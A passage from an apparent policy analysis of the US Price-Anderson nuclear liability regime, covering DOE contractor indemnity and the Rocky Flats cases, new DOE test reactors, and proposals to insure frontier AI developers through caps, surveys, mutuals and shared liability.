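| $5 million | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

Raising everyone's payment from $5 million to $65 million brought the improvements forward by less than three months. Adding the discount brought them forward by almost two more years.

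The discount is worth more to an owner because it applies after an accident at any plant. If 100 reactors each have a 0.03% chance of an accident each year, there is about a 3% chance of an accident somewhere. A 30% discount on a $65 million payment is $19.5 million, so the discount is worth about $585,000 a year. With equal payments, the improvements reduce an owner's expected payment only by making an accident at its own plant less likely, which is worth 0.003% of $65 million, or about $2,000 a year.

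These delays come from a model and depend on its assumptions about costs and odds. The behaviour of real owners gives the model some support. Those whose plants had more equipment failures and operating errors that led to long shutdowns installed the new displays sooner. This suggests that owners respond to the risk of losing a plant, but it does not test whether the cap makes them less careful.

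Even good accident records would probably not reveal the effect of the large increase in the shared payment in 1988. The model predicts a very small effect from an equal increase for everyone, and the NRC and the industry's own inspectors were changing how plants ran at the same time.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the trial judge's. The Act gives owners very little financial reason to protect the public beyond what they would do to protect their own plants, but nobody has shown that it has caused an accident or made one more likely by a known amount. Because each owner's share of the payments doesn't depend on how safe its plants are, changing how owners divide the bill would probably improve safety more than raising the cap.

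Congress considered such changes in the mid-1980s. A Senate bill would have let the NRC charge some owners less than the standard payment, based on the size, location and hazards of their plants. A House bill would have let the federal government and other owners sue the operator of the damaged reactor to recover what they had paid. Victims would have kept their compensation, but the operator could have lost its protection from the cost. The Senate's committees could not agree on a final version, the House bill never reached the floor, and owners still pay equal shares.

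## Federal indemnity without a reactor licence: weapons-plant contractors and new test reactors

The House proposed making a reactor operator repay what others had spent on its accident. Congress fought for years over a similar proposal for government contractors, the companies that run nuclear weapons plants, laboratories and waste sites for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Most of these sites have no NRC licence, but the Price-Anderson Act still covers the contractors, on more generous terms than reactor owners get.

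### Cover without a premium

A reactor owner gets its liability cap by passing the NRC's safety review and buying insurance, while a Department of Energy (DOE) contractor only has to sign a contract for work that could cause a nuclear accident. Since 1988, DOE has had to indemnify every such contractor, even if the contract leaves out the indemnity clause, according to DOE's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023).

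Like a reactor owner's cover, the indemnity protects anyone else who may be liable for the accident. In 1957 a Senate committee gave the example of a plane that crashes into a reactor because the plane's owner neglected the engine. That owner could use the indemnity too. The cover applies even if a contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The main exclusions resemble those for reactor owners.

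The accident must still result from work for DOE. The Cotter Corporation bought radioactive waste for its own commercial use and later sued the government for indemnity, arguing that an AEC contractor had originally produced the waste. DOE replied that this link was too weak.

In 2005 Congress capped liability for contractors' accidents at $10 billion and told DOE to adjust the cap for inflation every five years. It rose to $13.7 billion in 2018 and $16.6 billion in 2023, close to the $16.3 billion for a large reactor, though the money comes from different sources.

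| | Owner of a large reactor | DOE contractor |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurer, for a premium | DOE |
| The rest, up to the cap | Owners of all large reactors | DOE |
| Usual owner of the damaged plant | The operating company | DOE |
| After gross negligence | The cap still applies | The indemnity still applies |

Taxpayers therefore pay from the first dollar. DOE can promise the full amount before Congress has appropriated the money, because the Act exempts these agreements from the usual ban on such promises.

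The Supreme Court upheld the cap for reactor owners partly because a utility would lose so much of its own in an accident. That reasoning is much weaker for a contractor, since the government usually owns the plant. DOE also reimburses many contractors for their costs, so they may not have to pay for safety measures. A careless contractor can lose its fee, future contracts and its reputation.

DOE does not buy insurance for these risks or require its contractors to buy it. It could not get much anyway. American Nuclear Insurers has routinely refused to cover contractors at existing sites, because of their history of lawsuits and contamination. In 1998 the insurers estimated that any policy would stop at $200 million, about 2% of the indemnity at the time, and would cost between $500,000 and $2 million a year. For 60 main contractors, the total would have been

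60 × $500,000 = $30 million a year, up to 60 × $2 million = $120 million a year

The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) uses these figures to argue that the indemnity is a bargain. Premiums over 28 years would have totalled between $840 million and $3.36 billion. The government paid $453 million over the same period in two large settlements: $78 million for the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio and $375 million for Rocky Flats in Colorado.

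That is a good reason not to buy the insurance, but only weak evidence that the indemnity is cheap. The count leaves out legal costs and the $20 million that DOE paid to settle a suit by Fernald workers and frequent visitors to the site. More importantly, a premium also covers the risk of a rare, very large accident that has not happened yet, and the government still carries that risk. The government also goes without the insurers' engineers, who inspect commercial reactors.

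### Rocky Flats: the criminal case

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium triggers for nuclear bombs. Dow Chemical ran the plant for the government from 1952 to 1975, and Rockwell International then ran it until 1989.

In 1989 the FBI raided the plant. Investigators suspected Rockwell of burning toxic waste in an incinerator that regulators thought was closed, and of dumping polluted water on the ground at night. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reports that prosecutors decided they could not prove the most important charges. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours for mishandling toxic waste, and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors said that none of these violations had put anyone outside the plant in imminent danger.

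Rockwell tried to cancel the deal after the government joined a whistle-blower's suit over the plant. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt and left the fine in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine*.

A House subcommittee thought the fine was too small. Rockwell had earned about $22.5 million from running the plant between 1987 and 1989, the period of the violations, which was $4 million more than the fine. The Justice Department answered that its prosecutors had made sound judgements on the evidence they had, and that critics did not know all the facts.

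The subcommittee also blamed DOE. For much of Rockwell's time at Rocky Flats, the department had the equivalent of two full-time employees overseeing the plant's environmental record. Special Grand Jury 89-2, which heard the evidence in Colorado, went much further in its 1992 report and accused DOE and Rockwell of conspiring to break environmental laws. No court convicted anyone of that, but the staffing figure shows how little DOE checked the contractor it indemnified.

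### Rocky Flats: the neighbours' suit

In 1990 landowners near the plant sued Dow and Rockwell over plutonium that had escaped onto their property. The case, *Cook v. Rockwell*, took more than 26 years.

A jury awarded the landowners $554 million in February 2006, according to *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*, an account by their lawyers, Berger Montague. With 18 years of interest, the 2008 judgment came to $926 million, which Kirkland & Ellis' *Big Suits* (2008) breaks down into $726 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Congress had banned punitive damages in 1988 for accidents where the government pays, but a court had already held in another case that the ban did not apply to older claims. The government confirmed that it would indemnify Boeing, which had taken over Rockwell's liability when it bought Rockwell's defence business.

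An appeals court threw out the judgment in 2010 because the judge had not told the jury what kind of injury the Act requires. In 2015 the same court let the landowners rely on Colorado's ordinary law of nuisance, and in May 2016 the companies settled for $375 million. Dow Chemical's *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities* (2016), part of its annual accounts, gives Dow's share as $131 million and Rockwell's as $244 million.

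The companies did not expect to pay any of the settlement themselves. Rockwell Automation, the successor company that signed it, told investors in *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016) that it expected indemnity. The Associated Press (2016) reported that DOE accepted that it was liable for some claims but could not immediately say whether it would pay the full amount. In December 2016 a federal board for contract disputes unanimously ordered the government to pay. Dow received its $131 million on 17 January 2017 and only then put the landowners' money into escrow.

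The government collected $18.5 million from Rockwell but had to pay $244 million on its behalf, about 13 times as much, or about eight times after adjusting the 1992 fine for inflation to 2016. The two sums were for different things, since the plea concerned toxic waste and the suit concerned plutonium. The case doesn't prove that the indemnity made Rockwell careless, but it shows that a contractor could commit crimes at an indemnified plant, make a profit there in the same years and leave taxpayers to pay the public's claims.

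### The repayment rule that Congress rejected

Congress had debated this problem before the raid. In June 1985 Keiki Kehoe, speaking for several environmental groups, proposed that DOE compensate the public in full and then recover the money from any contractor whose negligence had caused the accident. Victims would not have to wait for the outcome of DOE's case against the contractor. Senator Howard Metzenbaum proposed requiring repayment only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Morris Udall, who chaired one of the House committees responsible for the Act, wrote privately that the government should not bear the whole cost of an accident that was "the fault of a reckless contractor".

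In October 1985 an acting assistant secretary at DOE said the department would not object to repayment after gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But in February 1986 DOE opposed the idea because the terms were "legally imprecise" and might drive contractors away.

The contractors made the same two arguments, and others. According to the history Brown wrote for them, they said the rule would lead to more lawsuits because courts could not reliably distinguish levels of negligence. They also said that it would undo the benefit of covering everyone under one indemnity, and that if good companies left, DOE would have to use its own employees or weaker firms with too few assets to pay anyone.

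The point about lawsuits has some merit. If a contractor faced a $200 million bill, it and its subcontractors would try to blame each other. But if DOE had already paid the victims, these disputes would take up the companies' time and money without delaying compensation.

There is some evidence on whether contractors would carry out their threat to leave. The government's authority to offer the usual indemnity lapsed for a year in 1987, and DOE temporarily used a weaker, discretionary one for defence work. Five expiring contracts continued on those terms, but at least one major contractor refused to take on a new project with only that protection.

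The weaker indemnity also has a misconduct clause. The Department of Energy says it excludes liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the standard wording quoted in its report is narrower. Under that wording, if senior managers act in bad faith, the contractor loses cover for certain claims by the government and for damage to its own property, but not for claims by the public. An indemnity can therefore penalise misconduct without reducing victims' compensation.

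The votes were often close. In July 1987 a House committee split 21 to 21 on an amendment that combined penalties and repayment, and the full House then rejected it by 226 to 193. In the Senate, Dale Bumpers tried to save Metzenbaum's proposal by capping what a contractor could owe at its award fee, the performance payment under its contract. The cap removed most of the danger of bankruptcy, a main reason for opposing repayment, but the Senate still set the proposal aside by 53 to 41 in March 1988.

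### The penalties it chose instead

On the same day, the Senate voted 94 to 0 to let DOE fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for violating its nuclear safety rules. Senator Bennett Johnston, who managed the bill, called that "a tremendous penalty". Earlier drafts had set fines as high as $10 million for an accident, and one proposal allowed up to $30 million if the accident was caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The law also made it a crime for a contractor's managers or employees to knowingly and wilfully break a safety rule if this caused, or could have caused, a nuclear accident. A first offence can bring up to two years in prison.

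Suppose a contractor earns an award fee of $10 million a year. Through gross negligence, it violates a safety requirement for 60 days and causes $200 million of damage to the public. The table shows what each rule would cost the contractor if applied by itself, using the 1988 penalty before inflation adjustments.

| Rule | Victims receive | Contractor pays | Net cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
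| Indemnity with no penalty | $200 million | Nothing | $200 million |
| Penalty of $100,000 a day | $200 million | $6 million | $194 million |
| Repayment up to the award fee | $200 million | $10 million | $190 million |
| Full repayment | $200 million | $200 million, if it has the money | Nothing |

DOE can impose the penalty when it finds a violation, without waiting for an accident or proving gross negligence, an advantage the table does not capture. If DOE were certain to catch the violation, a contractor on a fixed-price contract that saved $2 million by ignoring a rule would lose the whole saving after 20 days. If the chance of being caught were only one in ten, the violation would have to last 200 days before the expected penalty cancelled the saving. The penalty would therefore do little to deter contractors if the department had only two people watching a plant.

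The threat of repayment, by contrast, does not depend on routine inspections, because a major accident is hard to hide, but it also seems remote to a manager worried about this month's schedule. Congress could have used both. At Rocky Flats, Rockwell earned $22.5 million and paid an $18.5 million fine, which left it $4 million ahead. Even the limited version of repayment would have taken back the $22.5 million and left Rockwell with an $18.5 million loss.

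The 1988 law exempted seven named non-profit contractors from civil penalties for their work at nine laboratories. Contractors had argued that large fines made no sense for organisations that earned little or nothing from the work. In 2005 Congress replaced the exemption with a limit, so that a non-profit contractor's penalties in any year cannot exceed the fees it receives under the contract that year. A non-profit with a $5 million fee would pay at most $5 million for a 100-day violation that would cost a for-profit company $10 million, and one with no fee would pay nothing.

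The House revived the idea of repayment in 2001, in a much weaker form. The government could have recovered money only after intentional misconduct by a corporate officer, manager or superintendent, and could have recovered no more than the contractor's profit from the contract. The House passed versions of this rule several times, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final law in 2005.

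### Evidence that the penalties work

DOE argues that the indemnity improves safety by attracting competent companies. Everyone DOE indemnifies must follow its safety rules and can face penalties for breaking them. DOE says its enforcement office has a "proven track record" and acts as a counterweight to managers under pressure over budgets and deadlines, the sort of check that Rocky Flats lacked. The contractors' group adds that DOE can cut fees, end contracts or bar a company from future work, and says there is no evidence that the indemnity has made anyone less careful.

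None of this measures the effect of the penalties. DOE is assessing its own programme, and its report does not compare accident rates before and after 1988 or between contractors with more and less to lose. The lack of evidence of carelessness also offers limited reassurance, because there is no group of similar contractors without an indemnity to compare with the indemnified ones.

Accidents have continued under the penalties, though one accident is little evidence of how many others the penalties prevented. In May 2019 a subcontractor of Los Alamos National Laboratory accidentally broke open a sealed source of radioactive caesium at the University of Washington. No more than 1.25 curies escaped, but more than 200 researchers and other staff had to move out, and the total cost was about $150 million. At $100,000 a day, a violation would have to last 1,500 days for the penalty to reach that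 amount.

The penalties are probably better than nothing, and they reach violations that repayment would miss. As a replacement for liability they are very small.

### New reactors under DOE's authority

DOE's role has recently grown to include reactors that private companies hope to sell. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One directed the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another directed DOE to authorise test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of having at least three reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

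DOE selected 11 projects in August 2025. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first to start, reaching criticality at Idaho National Laboratory in early June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed later that month. Deployable Energy's Unity was third, as Patel (2026) reported in *Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*. The Department of Energy (2026) then announced that Aalo Atomics had started the fourth early on 4 July.

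A fifth company, Oklo, had started a reactor near Lockhart, Texas, by early August. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) adds that DOE had approved the safety design of Deep Fission's underground reactor. Westinghouse tested its eVinci design that month at a government research centre in Nevada.

These starts met the president's goal, but several, including the first, were at "zero power", meaning that the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Very little radioactive material builds up in the fuel, so a serious release is unlikely. Zero-power tests also provide little evidence about cooling at full power, worn equipment or tired operators, which are more likely to cause trouble at a commercial plant.

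### Which indemnity covers a test reactor

The Act's DOE indemnity applies to work under a DOE contract unless the NRC's own system covers it. DOE interprets "contract" broadly but requires that DOE itself benefit directly from the arrangement, a test that a simple grant usually fails. DOE includes the indemnity in more flexible research agreements when they replace an ordinary purchase contract, and decides case by case when they replace financial assistance.

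Test reactors don't fit the DOE indemnity perfectly, because the companies pay for them and hope to profit from the designs. But a reactor can normally avoid an NRC licence through DOE only if the company builds or runs it under contract with DOE and on DOE's behalf. The government could not easily rely on that contract to avoid licensing and then deny that it triggers the indemnity. Companies whose agreements qualify as such contracts should therefore have the full DOE cover.

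A small NRC-licensed power reactor needs up to $74 million of private insurance, and its liability is generally capped at $560 million. Under DOE's usual arrangement, the owner of a test reactor would buy no nuclear liability insurance, and the cap would be $16.6 billion. Accident victims would have about 30 times as much money available, all of it from taxpayers. The owner would still bear the loss of its own reactor, unlike a weapons-plant contractor, and DOE could fine it for breaking safety rules.

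Once a company sells a reactor of the same design to a commercial customer that needs an NRC licence, the NRC's insurance and indemnity rules apply instead of this cover.

### The dispute over a faster review

The government argues that the NRC became so cautious that it almost stopped new reactors from being built. The order to the NRC states that companies completed 133 of the reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It criticises the agency for charging applicants by the hour and for trying to reduce very small risks without counting the benefits of nuclear power. On this view, small test reactors let companies learn from real machines before applying for a commercial licence.

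A rule the NRC completed on 22 October 2026 lets applicants rely on analyses and test data from DOE and military demonstrations, as Patel (2026) explains in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. Reusing good data is sensible, but the president's order also told the NRC not to revisit risks that the earlier reviews had addressed. If DOE missed a problem in a test reactor, the NRC might miss it in every commercial copy.

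Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists argue that the orders weaken independent oversight. DOE is both promoting the test reactors and approving their safety, under a deadline set by the president. Congress broke up the AEC in the 1970s partly to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. Rocky Flats shows what can happen when DOE has production targets and few inspectors, although the department has since created a separate enforcement office.

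The critics' strongest point is that the orders leave the liability cap in place. The Supreme Court defended the cap on the ground that it did not weaken the licensing review, so making that review lighter removes part of the defence. Shavell's model would support a somewhat looser safety standard if liability gave firms a strong reason to exceed it, but these companies would owe the public little or nothing after an accident.

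Some NRC requirements may cost a lot and prevent little harm, and removing those would be an improvement with or without a liability cap. But if the government removes the wrong ones, it cannot cite liability as a safeguard. It could have paired the faster review with a stronger financial incentive, for example by making developers repay part of the indemnity after serious violations, up to their profit from the design.

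### Japan's lenders

The Act's protection has also become an issue for foreign investors. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduces part of a Financial Times report of 23 July, describes a dispute over small modular reactors planned for Tennessee and Alabama. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had agreed in March to provide funding and industrial help as part of a promise to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Japanese negotiators then worried that their lenders might be liable for an accident.

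Four people familiar with the talks said that the US Commerce Department had promised verbally that the state-backed Japan Bank for International Cooperation and other lenders would not be. Nobody had put the promise into legal terms, and the people said doing so could take months or years.

The worry is understandable, because US law, unlike Japan's, lets victims sue companies other than the operator. But a bank that only lends money would rarely be at fault under ordinary US accident law. If a court held it liable for an accident at an NRC-licensed plant, the same insurance and cap that protect a valve maker should protect the bank.

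The commerce secretary's verbal promise is therefore probably right about the outcome, but it cannot stop someone from suing, and a court would apply the Act, not the promise. The Act also does not protect a lender from its most likely loss, an accident that destroys the plant and leaves the borrower unable to repay.

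## Proposals to insure AI developers on the nuclear model

Like reactor owners in 1957, frontier AI developers could face claims that neither they nor their insurers could pay. Cristian Trout, who studies insurance and AI, has proposed several ways to adapt the nuclear scheme to these developers, but has since changed his mind about one of his main reasons. Other writers have proposed making developers pay for near-misses or for each other's debts, and some doubt that insurers would make AI safer.

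### A cap with compulsory insurance

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes a special rule for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the cost of the damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

After such an event, only the developer of the AI model would be liable, and victims would not have to prove fault. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

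US nuclear law lets victims sue companies other than the plant operator, although the operator's insurance pays. For AI, Trout would shield every company except the developer from such suits. He argues that developers can usually prevent this kind of harm at the lowest cost, and that insurers can offer more cover if they face claims against only one party. But victims could not sue a business that removed a model's safeguards before using it, and the developer could recover what it paid them only if its contract with that business allowed it.

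Trout gives several reasons for the cap. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without one. Bankruptcy limits what a company can pay even without a cap, so a high cap with compulsory insurance can make it pay more. AI may also benefit people who do not pay for it, which in his view justifies keeping premiums affordable. He also thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would lead developers to do less without taking more care.

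The care model supports his point about bankruptcy, but only if the insurance is close to the cap. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. A safety measure costing $60 million a year would halve that chance, saving society an expected $250 million a year. The table assumes that premiums fall in line with the risk.

| Arrangement | Most that the developer and its insurer can pay | Developer's yearly saving from the measure |
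|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $50 billion | $25 million |
| Cap of $200 billion, insurance of $20 billion | $70 billion | $35 million |
| Cap of $200 billion, insurance of $200 billion | $200 billion | $100 million |
| No cap, insurance of $500 billion | $500 billion | $250 million |

The developer would still reject the measure if it had $20 billion of insurance. In later work, Trout estimates that this is about the most any company can buy, so insurance could cover only about a tenth of a $200 billion cap.

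Trout's claim about care above $200 billion is harder to support. In the model, a higher cap always makes safety worth more to a fully insured developer. If the safety measure cost $150 million a year, a developer with $200 billion of insurance would reject it, but one with $500 billion would take it. Trout could be right only if developers had no such measures left to buy, and he gives no evidence of that. Doing less development may also be the right response, because a developer should not go ahead with a training run whose expected damage is greater than its benefits.

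Trout's best argument for compulsory insurance does not depend on the cap. The developers that most underestimate the risks may be the most successful, because they move fastest. They can ignore the possibility of a disaster, but they would still have to pay an insurance premium every year.

### A state indemnity with a fee set by survey

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes a compulsory government indemnity for disasters too large for insurers to cover. It would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. Developers would pay a fee for each training run.

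A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and regularly survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it is. If they put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from a training run at one in 10,000, that risk would add $100 million to the fee.

The agency could not check these answers against a record of past disasters. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 to reward honest answers when nobody can verify them. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

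score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. The full method adds a second score for predicting the other answers accurately.

Suppose experts are asked whether the chance of a disaster is above one in 10,000. Each starts out thinking that either 40% or 10% of the group privately believes it is, with both equally likely. An expert who believes it treats her own view as evidence that the belief is common, so she puts the chance that the figure is 40% at four in five and predicts that 34% of the group will answer yes. An expert who does not believe it predicts 22%.

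If 40% answer yes, the average prediction is 26.2%, and "yes" scores ln(40 ÷ 26.2) = 0.42. If only 10% answer yes, the average prediction is 23.0%, and "yes" scores ln(10 ÷ 23.0) = −0.83. Weighting these scores by the probability each expert assigns to them gives these expected scores.

| Expert's real belief | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is above one in 10,000 | 0.17 | −0.12 |
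| The chance is not above one in 10,000 | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth, as long as they expect most of the others to do the same. Their honest answers can still be wrong, and if they know little about the risk, the fee will reflect their ignorance. Larger rewards would give them a reason to find out more.

Developers would also have a reason to understate the risk, since that would lower their fees. Trout's main safeguard is to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. A developer could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the risk, which Trout sees as a useful obstacle to collusion, though it could also bias the estimates upwards. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, impose heavy fines for collusion and reward whistle-blowers.

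The bigger weakness is that the survey may not distinguish between developers. Trout's sample question concerns the chance of a disaster from an AI trained with a given amount of compute, and he recommends basing the fee on compute, so two developers with equally large training runs might pay the same even if one was much more careful. He criticised the early nuclear fee for the same fault. If six similar developers each paid a fee based on their average risk, each would receive only a sixth of the saving from its own improvements. The agency could ask about each company separately, but outside experts would then need to know a lot about how each one works.

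Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Research by one developer can help all of them, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Under a formula called quadratic financing, the government tops up private contributions to each project until

total funding = (the sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If one developer gives $40 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $10 million each, the government adds $120 million, for a total of $160 million. The formula favours research that several developers find useful. It also rewards developers for secretly agreeing to fund each other's projects, which would be easy in such a small industry.

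He also recommends an expiry date, or terms that move more of the risk to private companies over time, as the early Price-Anderson renewals did.

### Why Trout changed his mind

In his December 2025 review of regulation by insurance, Trout asked whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the largest that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many startups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. He was surprised to conclude that companies' inability to pay damages was not the main problem.

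His figures date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. Later funding rounds valued it at several times that amount. The company could probably pay $20 billion now, though a disaster might scare off investors just when it needed to raise more money.

This strengthens Trout's answer to the question he asked, but the $20 billion figure measures what insurers can cover, not what an AI disaster could cost. A developer with $50 billion of assets is judgment-proof against a $500 billion disaster even with a $20 billion policy. His result shows that ordinary insurance can do little about judgment-proofness at the largest companies, but the problem may still be large.

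Trout now gives more weight to competition. Developers have a commercial reason to stop chatbots from inventing facts, because customers notice, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers. Safety research is expensive to start and easy for rivals to copy. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, yet no company has a reason to consider the others' losses. Founders may also be overconfident.

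He expects that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but he also cites a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted developers to prioritize safety research more.

Trout thinks a broad rule requiring many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would use captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their owner. He would instead require each of the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and would not let them buy it from their own captives.

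Insurers told him that a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year. A reactor site's $500 million policy costs about 0.2%. At 10%, an insurer would break even if it paid out the full limit once every ten years, ignoring expenses. A $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at these rates, but he expects insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million of coverage.

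Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned by the developers, like the one reactor owners formed after Three Mile Island. The developers' mutual could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to them. If the developers refused to cooperate, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

He adds that a single insurer for the whole industry works best with strict liability. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by what its competitors do, so the insurer could save money by keeping everyone's standards low.

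Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from more demand for AI insurance. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he finished the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it. He has continued to promote the idea with two colleagues there, Dattani and Rune Kvist. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that a mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research.

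### The coverage tower

A mutual could not pay for the largest disasters by itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) sketches a "coverage tower", in which each source of money starts to pay when the one below it runs out. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers, though they did not all endorse every claim.

Insurers and the developers' mutual would pay for smaller catastrophes. Trout and colleagues think private insurance could cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The state would have to provide most of the money for anything much larger, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, also proposes private insurance, an industry pool and federal support, but would use the pool for recurring smaller losses.

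Catastrophe bonds could add money from investors, who pay in advance, earn high interest and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that the bonds could also push developers towards stricter safety standards. Trout and colleagues are more cautious, because investors know much less than developers about the risk and someone would still have to carry out an expensive assessment. The bonds are also a costly form of cover, because investors must put up the full amount, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

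In return for a backstop, the government could require developers to improve their security, disclose more information and pay premiums. It could also help insurers set prices by sharing summary results from its classified tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons. Trout and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act as a model and describe the government as paying the top layer of coverage under the Act, but the government has made no firm promise to do so for large reactors.

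These requirements cover what a developer must do to get or keep the backstop, but not what happens if it secretly breaks the rules and then causes a disaster. The state could pay the victims and recover the money from the developer, as Congress considered doing with weapons-plant contractors. Opponents of that proposal said it could bankrupt good contractors. Their objection is weaker for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, which could repay a large sum and survive.

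### Sharing the cost among six developers

The nuclear industry's second layer works partly because many reactors share it. Before the surcharge, it provides about $15 billion, or $158 million from each of 95 reactors. If six AI developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe $2.5 billion, about 16 times the share per reactor.

The advantage of a small pool is that each developer would have more reason than a reactor owner does to be careful, and to insist that the other five were careful too. With equal shares, a developer would pay a sixth of the cost of its own accident, whereas a reactor owner pays about 1% for each reactor it has.

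The greater danger is that several developers suffer losses at once. They use similar methods, and one type of attack might work against several of their models. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of causing $15 billion of damage, and the pool holds $15 billion. The pool could pay for only one such loss.

| | Accidents are unrelated | All six happen together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one accident in a year | 5.9% | 1% |
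| Chance of more than one | 0.15% | 1% |
| Usual damage in a year with an accident | $15 billion | $90 billion |
| Share of that damage the pool can pay | 100% | 17% |

The average damage is $900 million a year in both cases, but the pool helps little if the accidents happen together. Even a single accident could make it harder to collect the money, because investors might abandon every AI company at once. Trout and colleagues point out that three companies' models account for more than 80% of business use, so one fault could also harm thousands of customers at the same time.

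Smaller developers could not pay $2.5 billion. The French company Mistral had revenue of about $30 million a year when Trout collected his figures. A charge based on revenue would be fairer, but even fewer companies would pay most of the total.

The federal nuclear indemnity shrank as more reactors joined the pool. That is less likely to happen with frontier AI, because the cost of training the best models favours a few large companies. A federal indemnity for AI developers could therefore last much longer, unless they took on larger shares of the liability as they grew.

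### Paying for near-misses and for other companies' debts

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. As Trout explains, courts would add punitive damages when an AI system caused a limited harm linked to a much larger, uninsurable risk. Suppose a system does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from the larger disaster is $1 billion, so the developer might owe $1 billion on top of the $10 million.

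This has an advantage over a fund for victims because the developer pays while it still has money. It could even deter developers from risking a disaster after which nobody could sue. Trout's definition of a critical AI occurrence also includes near-misses, but ordinary damages for a near-miss may be small.

Trout objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate developers' constitutional right to due process. Warning incidents might be rare, and juries would have to guess at the larger risk. In the example, a jury that estimated that risk at one in 10,000 would cut the award from $1 billion to $100 million. Developers might expect more protection from spending money on lawyers than from spending it on safety.

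The objection about guesswork also applies to Trout's survey, which needs the same kind of estimate. Developers would at least know Trout's fee in advance, and experts would set it. But a developer could pay the fee without changing its conduct, while Weil's approach would let a court respond to what a particular company did. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches, unless they copied the Price-Anderson Act's ban on punitive damages where the government pays.

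According to Trout, Weil would also have insurance start only after a developer had lost all its own assets. This would protect against poor monitoring by insurers, because the developer would still have everything it owned at stake even if its premium did not change with its behaviour.

Ben Gil Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025). If a developer could not pay for all the damage from a disaster it caused, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. For example, if one of six developers caused $15 billion of damage but had only $5 billion, the other five would have to cover the remaining $10 billion, assuming they could all pay their shares.

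| Rule | Responsible developer pays | Each of the other five pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $5 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Equal shares, as in the nuclear pool | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
| Shared residual liability | $5 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |

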